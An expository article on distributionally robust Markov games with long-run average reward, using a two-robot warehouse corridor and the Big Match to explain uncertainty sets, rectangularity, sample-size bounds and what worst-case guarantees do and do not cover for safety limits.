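# Safety constraints in Markov games with uncertain dynamics: what worst-case long-run guarantees cover

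## Markov games, uncertain dynamics and long-run averages

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a model of several agents acting repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step, the environment is in one of several states, all agents act simultaneously, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the two-player version in 1953. Researchers have since applied Markov games to warehouse robots, communication networks, road vehicles, financial markets and electricity trading.

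Classical theory assumes that the probabilities of the next state are known. In practice, people estimate them from records or a simulator, and the estimates contain errors. A distributionally robust Markov game replaces the single table of probabilities with a set of tables and evaluates each agent by the reward it would receive under the worst table in the set. Recent work extends this to long-run average rewards. A lower bound on an agent's reward across all admissible dynamics resembles what a safety engineer wants, which is an upper bound on harm across the same dynamics, but the two differ in ways that become clear only once the terms are defined.

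### The model

In a simple example, a robot carries goods through a warehouse corridor that is either clear or jammed. While the corridor is clear, the robot drives either fast, for a reward of 1 per step, or slowly, for 0.85. Driving fast raises the chance of a jam at the next step from 0.05 to 0.125. In a jam the robot earns nothing and can only wait, and the jam clears with probability 0.5 per step. This is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities, so an hour-old jam is as likely to clear at the next step as a new one. If real jams behave differently, the modeller has to add states until the property holds.

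A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use everything that has happened so far, and it may randomise. Grand-Clément (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that policies with memory are hard to store and that randomised ones are hard to justify to practitioners, for example in a hospital. Most of the theory works with stationary policies, which choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. For a single agent with a known kernel and finitely many states and actions, this restriction does not reduce the best achievable value.

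Adding a second robot turns the example into a Markov game. The corridor is still clear or jammed, and each robot picks its own speed. The chance of a jam is 0.05 if both drive slowly, plus 0.075 for each robot that drives fast. A joint policy consists of one policy per robot. If the second robot's policy stays fixed, the first robot faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the second robot's behaviour included in the kernel and the rewards. Many proofs about games use this reduction.

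### Discounted and average reward

An endless run produces an endless stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and there are two standard ways to turn it into one number. The discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Grand-Clément mentions the reading that the model had in the 1950s: $1-\gamma$ is the probability that the process stops after any given step and pays nothing from then on. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore describes a system with an expected life of 100 steps.

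The average reward is

$$g^{\pi}(s) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big].$$

The definition uses the lower limit because the running average does not converge under some policies, and the lower limit then gives the pessimistic value. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, call the average the more natural measure for systems with no planned end, such as a warehouse or a power market, and warn that policies tuned to discounted reward can perform poorly in them. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, write that in some applications the discount factor serves only to make the algorithms converge and has no natural interpretation.

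The choice between a long-run average and a discounted sum matters more for harm than for profit. Suppose a machine breaks for good with probability 0.001 per step. In the long run it is always broken, so the average share of broken time is 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and weights scaled to sum to 1, the discounted share is only 0.09. A machine that is certain to fail would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.1 on discounted breakage. The long-run average, however, ignores temporary damage. A system that does damage for its first million steps and none afterwards has an average damage of zero, so the average suits steady operation but is no use for the start-up phase.

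For the corridor the average is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the chance that a clear corridor jams at the next step, $q$ the chance that a jammed one clears, and $x$ the long-run share of time with a jam. Jams begin as often as they end, so $(1-x)p = xq$, which gives

$$x = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

The same number follows from durations: a jam lasts $1/q$ steps on average and a clear spell $1/p$.

With several agents there is in general no single best joint policy, because each agent has its own reward. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy $\pi^*$ from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its policy alone:

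$$g_i^{\pi^*} \ge g_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i})} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i,$$

where $\pi^*_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the others. The two robots give this table.

| Speeds while the corridor is clear | Chance of a jam | Share of time jammed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.773 each |
| One fast, one slow | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.800 for the fast robot, 0.680 for the slow one |
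| Both fast | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.714 each |

Driving fast earns more than driving slowly whether the partner is slow (0.800 versus 0.773) or fast (0.714 versus 0.680). The equilibrium is therefore for both to drive fast, although each would earn more if both slowed down, and the corridor would be jammed a third as often. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the outcome need not be good for the group or for anything the rewards leave out.

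### The worst case over a set of dynamics

Keep both robots at the fast speed, and suppose the operators know the two probabilities only roughly: $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. How to get such intervals from data is a question for statistics. The collection of all kernels that fit the intervals is the uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{P}$. The robust average reward of agent $i$ under a joint policy $\pi$ is its lowest average reward over the set,

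$$g_{\mathcal{P},i}^{\pi} = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} g_{P,i}^{\pi},$$

and a robust Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent can raise this worst-case figure by changing its policy alone.

The worst case for harm is computed the same way, with a maximum in place of the minimum. The share of jammed time, $p/(p+q)$, rises with $p$ and falls with $q$, so the worst kernel has $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.4$. There the corridor is jammed 0.429 of the time, compared with 0.286 at the midpoints, $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$. If the warehouse allows jams at most 0.35 of the time, the joint policy meets the limit under the expected dynamics and breaks it under the worst. About a sixth of the rectangle of admissible pairs exceeds the limit. This fraction is not the probability of a violation, because the uncertainty set assigns no probabilities to the kernels. A worst-case guarantee requires every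 admissible pair to meet the limit, so the robots would have to drive in a way that keeps $p$ below about 0.215 even when jams clear at the slowest admissible rate.

The corridor's worst-case long-run share of time jammed is the same whether $p$ and $q$ are fixed or vary over time within their intervals. If the corridor is jammed with probability $x$ now, it is jammed at the next step with probability $x(1-q) + (1-x)p$. As long as $p + q$ stays below 1, this expression grows with $x$ and $p$ and shrinks as $q$ grows, so a time-varying kernel cannot push the long-run share above 0.429, the value when $p$ is fixed at its maximum and $q$ at its minimum. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a more general version of this equivalence for a single agent.

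The equivalence depends on the shape of the set, and Grand-Clément gives an example where the difference is large. An agent stands at a fork. One road leads to a good stop with reward 1, the other to a bad stop with reward 0, and from either stop the agent returns to the fork. The good road is fixed, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. The best stationary policy tosses a coin and reaches the good stop on half its trips. A policy with memory tries one road, sees where it leads, and chooses correctly on every later trip, so restricting the agent to stationary policies halves its long-run reward. If the roads could swap between trips, experience would be worthless and the restriction would do no harm.

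In a game, every agent computes its own minimum, and the kernels that produce these minimums can differ. Roch and Wang speak of a "player-specific environment". For example, the worst kernel for a repair contractor who earns 1 for each jammed step is $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.6$, under which the corridor is jammed a fraction 0.143 of the time. Under the robots' worst kernel, that fraction is 0.429. No single corridor can have both kernels, so the agents' floors are all valid under the true kernel but cannot all be tight. One consequence is that a zero-sum game stops being zero-sum once both players count only on their worst cases.

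### Where the idea comes from

Operations researchers turned to worst-case analysis because of estimation error. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, noted that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities and that, in many practical problems, estimates of those probabilities are far from accurate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, assigned each state and action a set of possible next-state distributions and defined a policy's value as its minimum expected reward over these sets. Satia and Lave had already let the transition kernel vary within a given set in 1973, and a few others followed in the 1990s.

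Iyengar made the problem tractable by requiring the uncertainty set to be rectangular, meaning that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. The corridor's set is rectangular because any admissible $p$ can be combined with any admissible $q$. The set for the two roads at the fork is not, because if one road is good, the other is bad. Iyengar took the condition from the economics of decisions under ambiguity and warned that it is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon, although its effects are less serious when the decision-maker is restricted to stationary policies.

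Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, extended worst-case analysis to games with any number of players and discounted costs. They assume that the uncertain quantities take new values from the uncertainty set at every visit to a state, so the players have nothing to learn beyond the set itself and stationary policies are a natural choice. They also state that each player guards against errors in the game's data, but not against the other players' strategies. In the corridor example, the figure of 0.429 is for the case where both robots drive fast. If the second robot parks across the passage instead, the intervals for $p$ and $q$ no longer apply, and the guarantee fails even though the dynamics stayed within the uncertainty set.

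Zhang, Sun and colleagues brought the model to machine learning in 2020 with *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*. Their motivating example was autonomous car racing, where policies that work in a simulator often do badly on a real track. They treat the uncertainty as an extra player, "nature", who picks the worst model against each agent. Their definition covers uncertain rewards and transitions, but their algorithms only handle the case where the transition probabilities are known exactly and the rewards are uncertain. The paper is therefore weaker evidence about unknown dynamics than its title suggests.

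All of this work on games concerned discounted reward. Average reward was studied later, first for a single agent. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that as the discount factor approaches 1, the suitably scaled worst-case discounted value approaches the worst-case average. Roch and Wang report that a separate proof in that paper, meant to show that the central equation for the robust average reward has a solution, is incorrect, and that several later algorithms relied on it. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that when the uncertainty set is closed and rectangular, a single agent can achieve the best worst-case average with a stationary deterministic policy. Roch and Wang then extended the average criterion to games and proved that equilibria exist under conditions on which states can be reached from which others.

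### Irreducible, weakly communicating and multichain games

The long-run average depends only on the distant future, so where the process ends up matters much more than it does under discounting, which gives the distant future little weight. Three diagrams, each with three states, show what can happen in the long run.

The corridor can be clear, crowded or jammed. It may go from clear to crowded, from crowded to jammed, and from jammed back to clear. Suppose each of these transitions has positive probability whatever the robots do and whichever admissible kernel is the true one. The game is then irreducible, meaning that every state can be reached from every other under all stationary policies and all admissible kernels. The starting state doesn't affect the long-run average, and almost every individual run has the same average as the expectation. Irreducibility also limits safety, because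 every state, including the harmful ones, takes up a positive share of time. Careful driving can reduce the share of time spent in jams, but no policy can bring it to zero.

A warehouse with a gate that points left or right illustrates the weakly communicating case. The warehouse also has a start-up state, which it leaves after the first step and never enters again. Either robot can press a button, which swings the gate to the other side with a probability of at least 0.8. If nobody presses, the gate stays put. The game is not irreducible, because if neither robot ever presses, the gate stays where it started, and the average under that joint policy can depend on the start. But the game is weakly communicating, because each side can be reached from the other under some policy, and the definition requires only this, apart from states that are always left for good. The best worst-case average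 an agent can achieve is then the same from every start, since a robot that starts on the wrong side can correct its position, though a poor policy may do worse from one start than from another.

In a game, Roch and Wang require that each agent be able to make the connection by its own choice of policy, whatever stationary policies the others follow. The gate meets this condition because one press is enough to open it. If it took two simultaneous presses, one robot could cut the warehouse in two by never pressing, and the condition would fail. Roch and Wang also assume that the equation for an agent's best response has essentially one solution.

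A multichain game has several groups of states that the process cannot leave once it enters them. The smallest example, used by Roch and Wang, has a start state, a good state and a bad state. One joint action at the start sends the process either to the good state, where the first player receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, or to the bad state, where the reward is always 0. The average reward from the start is therefore the probability of reaching the good state. An average of 0.9 means that nine in ten runs average 1 and the rest average 0, whereas in the irreducible corridor it means that a single run goes well nine tenths of the time. Stationary policies can also be inadequate in multichain games, even when the kernel is known. Kardeş and colleagues point to the Big Match, a classic two-player game with average reward that has no value if the players are restricted to stationary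 strategies.

Small errors in the kernel also have different effects. In the irreducible corridor, a slightly larger $p$ gives a slightly larger share of jams. But suppose some admissible kernel moves the process from the good state to the bad state with probability one in a billion per step. The process eventually makes that move and cannot return, so the worst-case average from the good state is 0, whereas a kernel without that transition gives 1.

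## The uncertainty set and what it must contain

The modeler must decide whether the uncertainty set should include a transition with a probability of one in a billion. Every later result depends on that decision, because the theory guarantees the robust average reward only if the true kernel lies in the set. Grand-Clément states that, for sets built from random data, a worst-case figure holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel.

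A kernel has one row, a probability distribution over next states, for each state and joint action. The kernel for the two-robot corridor has five rows: one for each of the four speed combinations while the corridor is clear, and one for waiting while it is jammed. A bound on jams under one fixed joint policy requires only the rows that policy uses. A claim that the policy is an equilibrium also requires the other rows, since a deviating agent would use them. If the uncertainty set included every possible kernel, it would certainly contain the true one, but no useful bound on jams would hold, because one of those kernels keeps the corridor jammed forever.

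### Intervals, balls and the worst row

Most uncertainty sets consist of all kernels within some distance of a nominal kernel, which is usually an estimate or a simulator. Let $\hat p$ be a row of the nominal kernel and $p$ a candidate for the true row. An interval set limits each entry separately, $|p(s')-\hat p(s')| \le \epsilon(s')$. If the limit is the same for all entries, the set is an $L_\infty$ ball. Other sets limit a single number for the whole row, such as the $L_1$ distance, the total variation distance or the Kullback–Leibler distance:

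$$\|p-\hat p\|_1=\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|,\qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)=\tfrac12\|p-\hat p\|_1,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

*Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) lists $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls among the commonly used sets. In the corridor, with a nominal jam probability of 0.2, the interval from 0.1 to 0.3 is the same set as a total variation ball of radius 0.1 or an $L_1$ ball of radius 0.2. The $L_1$ radius is 0.2 because raising the chance of a jam by 0.1 also lowers the chance of a clear corridor by 0.1, and the $L_1$ distance counts both changes. A Kullback–Leibler ball with an upper limit of 0.3 has a radius of about 0.028 and extends down only to 0.111.

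The choice of distance matters more for events that have probability zero under the nominal kernel $\hat p$. The Kullback–Leibler distance is infinite if $p$ gives such an event positive probability. If the records show no robot breaking down, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded frequencies therefore excludes breakdowns, however large its radius. By contrast, a total variation ball of radius 0.1 admits a breakdown probability of 0.1 per step, even if engineers know that the true figure is below one in a million. For rare damage, a separate bound based on engineering knowledge is safer than either ball.

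Finding the worst row in a total variation ball takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose the corridor is crowded, the nominal chances of finding it clear, crowded or jammed at the next step are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and continuing from these states is worth 10, 8 and 3. The nominal expectation is 6.7. With a radius of $\sigma = 0.2$, the worst row shifts 0.2 of probability to the jammed state and takes it from the most valuable states first: 0.1 from clear, then 0.1 from crowded. The new row is 0, 0.5, 0.5, with an expectation of 5.5. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent formula that replaces the search over rows with a search over one number $\alpha$ between the lowest and the highest value:

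$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\le\sigma}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min(V(s'),\alpha)-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

In the example, the best cap is $\alpha = 8$, which again gives $6.5 - 0.2\cdot 5 = 5.5$. An algorithm does this calculation for every row, updates the state values, and repeats both steps until the values converge.

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) uses a contamination set, whose rows have the form $(1-R)\hat p + R\,p'$ for an arbitrary distribution $p'$. At each step, the nominal row $\hat p$ applies with probability $1-R$ and $p'$ applies with probability $R$. For $R = 0.2$, the worst case in the example is $0.8\cdot 6.7+0.2\cdot 3=5.96$. This is milder than the worst case of 5.5 over the total variation ball of the same radius, because that ball is strictly larger and contains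 the contamination set.

### Rectangularity and the order of moves

The row-by-row calculation is correct only if the set is rectangular, or more fully (s,a)-rectangular, where s is the state and a is the action (in a game, the joint action). Grand-Clément shows that the general case can be hard even when there are no decisions to make. The problem can be described as a traveller who moves at random along one-way roads between towns and receives a reward of 1 on each visit to the home town. In every admissible kernel, the probabilities of arriving at each town from all the others add up to 1, so the rows can't be chosen independently. The worst kernel delays the return home for as long as possible, and the longest possible delay is a round trip through every town. Computing the worst-case discounted reward would therefore reveal whether such a round trip exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle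 problem. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large maps.

An s-rectangular set allows links between the rows of different actions in the same state, but not between the rows of different states. In the game against nature, an (s,a)-rectangular set means that nature moves after the agents and picks a row for the actions they have just taken. With an s-rectangular set, nature picks the rows for all actions in a state together, knowing the agents' policies but not the actions they draw. Grand-Clément therefore pairs the (s,a)-rectangular model with games of perfect information and the s-rectangular model with games in which both sides move at once. For a single agent with discounted payoffs, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, point out that models with (s,a)-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets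 include all turn-based stochastic games.

The order of play can change the guarantee. Suppose that, at the fork with two roads, the left road leads to the good stop with probability $p$ and the right one with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that tosses a coin reaches the good stop on half its trips, whatever $p$ is. The smallest (s,a)-rectangular set around these kernels also contains one in which both roads lead to the bad stop. The guarantee over this set is zero, and tossing a coin doesn't help because nature moves after the toss.

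Suppose that the size of the loads in the corridor determines both uncertain probabilities. Large loads jam the corridor more often, but staff notice them and clear them sooner, so the pair $(p,q)$ lies on the line from $(0.1, 0.4)$ to $(0.3, 0.6)$. The highest share of jammed time on this line is $0.3/0.9 = 0.333$. A rectangular set also includes $p = 0.3$ with $q = 0.4$, a combination that never occurs, which raises the worst case to 0.429. With a limit of 0.35, an operator who uses the rectangular set would slow the robots down unnecessarily. This error is on the safe side because enlarging a set cannot lower the worst-case harm.

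### Kernels that change during the run

In a real corridor, $p$ and $q$ change with the shift, the season and the state of the floor. These changes do not worsen the worst case as long as $p$ and $q$ stay within their intervals. The same holds for any stationary joint policy and any rectangular set made of intervals or $L_1$ balls. Once the joint policy is fixed, choosing the worst-case dynamics is an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are the finitely many corner points of the set, and in such a process some stationary choice is optimal.

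The same argument covers some failures of the Markov property. If the probability of clearing a jam falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as the jam ages, the interval for $q$ contains all of these values and the bound still holds. The bound fails if jams older than an hour clear with probability 0.1.

### From observations to a set

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, build uncertainty sets from observed transitions with an inequality due to Weissman and colleagues. If $\hat p$ records the frequencies in $n$ independent observations of one row, and $S$ is the number of states, then

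$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\le(2^{S}-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability $\delta$ gives the number of observations for a chosen radius:

$$n=\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2^{S}-2}{\delta}.$$

The corridor has two states, so $2^S-2=2$, and an interval of ±0.1 for the jam probability corresponds to $\epsilon=0.2$. At 99% confidence, $n = 50\ln 200 = 264.9$, or 265 observations. For the intervals for $p$ and $q$ to hold jointly at 99%, an error probability of 0.005 for each is enough, so $n = 50 \ln 400 = 299.6$, or 300 observations per row. Covering all five rows jointly takes 346 observations per row. While both robots drive fast, the corridor is jammed 0.286 of the time, so 300 observations of a jam take about 1,050 steps.

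These numbers are somewhat high because the inequality holds for every possible row. A normal approximation gives about 106 observations if $p$ is near 0.2, and about 166 if $q$ is near 0.5. But the formula is valid only if $n$ is fixed in advance. A learner that checks its data after every observation and stops when the interval is narrow enough has many more chances to be wrong. He and Parker split the error probability over all possible values of $n$, which raises the 300 to about 990.

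More data can also turn a failed safety check into a pass. With intervals of ±0.1, the corridor's worst-case share of jammed time exceeds the limit of 0.35. With intervals of ±0.045 around the same estimates, it is exactly 0.35. That precision takes 1,480 observations per row, assuming the estimates don't change. In this case the robots' driving was acceptable, and the check failed because the operators knew too little about the corridor.

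The 99% applies to the method of collecting data, and it holds only if all observations come from one unchanging kernel. Suppose jams start with probability 0.05 on day shifts and 0.35 on night shifts. With equal numbers of observations from both, the estimate will be close to 0.2 and the interval will run from about 0.1 to 0.3, which contains neither true value. Collecting more data makes the problem worse because it narrows the interval around 0.2.

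Rare events are another weak point. A breakdown with a probability of 0.001 per step has about a three in four chance of never appearing in 300 observations. He and Parker avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows beforehand which transitions are possible, and their software gives each of these a probability of at least 0.00001. The uncertainty set still excludes any kind of failure that nobody thought to list as possible.

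### Joint actions and sample size

Five agents with five actions each have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ joint actions. Each state needs a row for every joint action, so two states need 6,250 rows. Estimating all of them to within ±0.1 at 99% confidence takes 702 observations per row, or 4.4 million in total. Ten agents with five actions each have 9.8 million joint actions in each state. Researchers call this growth the "curse of multiagency".

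Most results on how many samples an algorithm needs to find an approximate equilibrium are for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. $A_i$ is the number of actions of agent $i$, $\varepsilon$ is the most that an agent could still gain by deviating, and $\sigma$ is the smallest radius among the agents' uncertainty sets. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) obtained the bound with the product.

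| Work | Uncertainty set | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | Total variation ball for each joint action | $S H^3 \prod_i A_i \,\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Total variation ball for each agent's own action | $S H^6 \sum_i A_i \,\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination set for each joint action | $S H^3 \sum_i A_i \,\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}/\varepsilon^2$ |

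For five agents with five actions each, the sum of the action counts is 25, while their product is 3,125. The two bounds that use the sum are for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. In games with more than two agents, or with partly shared interests, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents, even without an uncertainty set.

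Shi, Gai and colleagues replaced the product with a sum by changing the uncertainty set. For each of its own actions, an agent averages the nominal rows over what the other agents' policies would do and draws one ball around that average. It then needs estimates only for its own five actions, not for every combination. In slides for the paper, they justify this with a finding from behavioural economics that people often weigh risk only after averaging over what others will do. The set moves whenever the other agents change their policies, so it is an awkward description of a physical environment. It does contain the true dynamics whenever each row of the true kernel lies within the radius of the nominal one, because averaging rows cannot increase their distance. It also contains other dynamics, including those that result from small changes in the other agents' behaviour.

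A bound that depends on the sum of the agents' action counts is not always smaller than one that depends on their product. With $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the higher powers of $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ increase the bound by a factor of 1,000, while replacing the product with the sum for five agents with five actions each reduces it by a factor of 125, from 3,125 to 25. Ignoring constants and logarithms, agents with five actions each get a smaller bound only when there are at least seven of them. Part of the increase arises because the worst case over a total variation ball is not linear in the estimated row, so sampling errors do not cancel. Over a contamination set it is linear, and Jiao and Li need no extra factor. They also prove that, for a fixed number of agents, no algorithm can do substantially better.

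All three results assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action. The samples are used to learn the simulator's kernel, while the designer picks the radius. Extra samples improve the equilibrium but provide no evidence that the real warehouse lies within the radius.

Learning without a simulator is harder, because the worst-case kernel may lead to states that the agents never visit under the nominal one. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, construct two games such that every learner's total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes in at least one of them. They avoid this problem with an extra assumption, which a modeller can satisfy by adding a failure state with a known value of zero. The worst-case kernel then shifts probability to that state, so the agents don't need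 to learn about unvisited states. *Online Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainties* (2025) proves that agents can learn efficiently from direct interaction with total variation and Kullback–Leibler sets. Given Zheng and Lin's lower bound, the total variation result must also restrict the games it covers.

He and Parker address coverage more directly. Their set contains the unknown true kernel with high probability and shrinks as data come in. They look for a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating under any kernel in the set. If the set contains the true kernel, this policy is an approximate equilibrium of the real game. A robust Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, because each agent compares only worst cases and might still do better by deviating under the true kernel. However, the stricter equilibrium may not exist.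 The method also works only for two players, and one central learner has to control both during training, which rules out learning against a real opponent.

In their experiments, such a guarantee took 5.9 million episodes for a game with four states, four joint actions and three-step episodes, at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 95% confidence. The proof multiplies the $L_1$ radius by $H^2/2$ to bound the error in the rewards, so the radius has to fall to 0.011, compared with 0.2 in the corridor. In a game where the useful states were hard to reach, the method took 43 million episodes, and choosing joint actions at random took 730 million.

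None of these sample sizes carries over to long-run averages. Jiao and Li's bound increases with the episode length $H$ even if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $H$, which keeps the error per step the same. He and Parker extend their result to runs without a fixed length, but only if the players can guarantee reaching a target state, where the run effectively ends.

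## Games with irreversible outcomes

Roch and Wang's theorems on robust equilibria cover irreducible and weakly communicating games. They must exclude games in which a single choice can permanently settle the outcome, because some of these games have no equilibrium in stationary policies even when every transition probability is known. In *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games*, Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto (2024) study the simplest kind, absorbing games, where the state can change at most once. They point out that reinforcement learning typically has to visit every state repeatedly, which an irreversible transition makes impossible.

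### The Big Match

The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step, player 1 chooses to continue or stop, and player 2 simultaneously predicts that choice. Player 1 receives 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 receives. The game goes on in this way until player 1 stops, after which the reward from that step repeats forever.

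| | Player 2 predicts "continue" | Player 2 predicts "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 continues | 0, and play goes on | 1, and play goes on |
| Player 1 stops | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |

Suppose player 1 stops with probability 0.01 at every step. If player 2 always predicts "stop", player 1 wins 99 steps on average, then stops against a correct prediction and receives 0 from then on. The average payoff over the first 10,000 steps is about 0.01, and the long-run average is 0. With a smaller positive stopping probability, player 1 stops later on average, but the long-run average is still 0. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can always predict "continue", and the average is again 0. Every stationary policy of player 1 therefore guarantees exactly 0.

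Player 2 can do much better by choosing each prediction by a coin toss. The prediction is then wrong half the time whatever player 1 does, so player 1 averages 1/2. No stationary policy can hold player 1 below 1/2, because if player 2 predicts "stop" with probability $y$, player 1 earns $y$ by always continuing and $1-y$ by stopping at once, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more.

The game has no stationary equilibrium. Player 1 can average at least 1/2 against any stationary policy of player 2, but player 2 can hold any stationary policy of player 1 to 0. Even approximate equilibria are ruled out below an error of 1/3, because in every pair of stationary policies at least one player could gain 1/3 or more by switching. In one of the pairs that come closest, player 1 never stops and player 2 predicts "stop" a third of the time. Player 1 then earns 1/3 but could earn 2/3 by stopping at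 once, while player 2 could reduce player 1's earnings to 0 by always predicting "continue".

A known kernel is an uncertainty set with one member, which is closed, convex and rectangular, so the Big Match is also a robust Markov game without a stationary robust equilibrium. Adding real uncertainty does not produce one. Suppose that stopping when player 2 has predicted "continue" leads to the permanent reward of 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.9 and 1, and that stopping when player 2 has predicted "stop" does so with a probability between 0 and 0.1. If player 1 ever stops, player 2 should always predict "stop". Player 1 should then never stop, but in that case player 2 should switch to "continue", and player 1 should stop.

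### Why reversibility matters

Roch and Wang prove that equilibria exist using a fixed-point theorem, which requires that when the other agents' policies converge, the limit of an agent's best responses is a best response to the limit of those policies. The Big Match violates this condition. If player 1 stops with any positive probability, however small, player 2's only best response is to predict "stop" every time, but if player 1 never stops, that response is the worst one available. In an irreducible game, the long-run average changes continuously with the policies, so this violation can't occur.

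A small change to the Big Match restores the equilibrium. Suppose that after a stop, the game restarts with probability $\delta$ per step. If player 1 stops with probability $x$ at each step of play, the long-run average is

$$\frac{(1-x)\,\delta}{x+\delta}\ \text{ against constant "stop"},\qquad \frac{x\,(1+\delta)}{x+\delta}\ \text{ against constant "continue"}.$$

The two are equal at $x=\delta/(1+2\delta)$, where both are 1/2. With $\delta=0.01$, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by stopping with probability 0.0098, and this policy and player 2's coin flip form an equilibrium. The modified game is still not irreducible, because two of its states cannot be reached from the others if player 1 never stops. But under any given pair of stationary policies, the process settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. Roch and Wang cite Sobel's 1971 work on the existence of equilibria in such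 games with known kernels.

Even with the guarantee restored, the average settles near 1/2 only after many rounds of play and waiting. One round lasts about 200 steps at $\delta=0.01$ and about two million at $\delta=10^{-6}$. Over a run of ten thousand steps, a game that restarts once in a million steps is effectively irreversible.

Discounting also hides the problem. The discounted Big Match has a stationary equilibrium with value 1/2 for every discount factor below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, player 1 stops with probability 1/101 per step, and this probability goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Each of these policies is optimal for its discount factor but guarantees a long-run average of only 0. Grand-Clément and colleagues use the game to warn that an optimal discounted policy can have a very poor long-run average, even with a discount factor very close to 1. Roch and Wang show that equilibria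 for large discount factors approximate average-reward equilibria, but only for irreducible games.

### Keeping score

Player 1 can come as close to 1/2 as desired by remembering how the game has gone. Blackwell and Ferguson found such a policy in 1968, and Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a full proof. Let $m$ be the number of wrong predictions so far minus the number of right ones, and let $M$ be a whole number that player 1 chooses in advance. At each step, player 1 stops with probability

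$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

With $M=9$, this probability is 0.01 at the start. It falls to 0.0025 when player 1 is ten points ahead, rises to 0.04 when player 1 is five points behind, and reaches 1 at nine points behind. Player 1 falls behind when player 2 keeps predicting "continue", which is when stopping is likely to benefit player 1.

The formula makes player 2 indifferent between the two predictions. If $n=m+M$ and a game that is still running is valued at 1/2, player 1 can expect $n/(2(n+1))$ from score $n$, which is 0.45 for $n=9$. If player 2 predicts "continue", player 1 stops with probability 0.01 and gets 1 forever. Otherwise the score drops to 8, which is worth 0.444, so the total is $0.01+0.99\cdot 0.444=0.45$. If player 2 predicts "stop", player 1 stops with probability 0.01 and gets nothing. Otherwise the score rises to 10, which is worth 0.4545, so the total is again 0.45.

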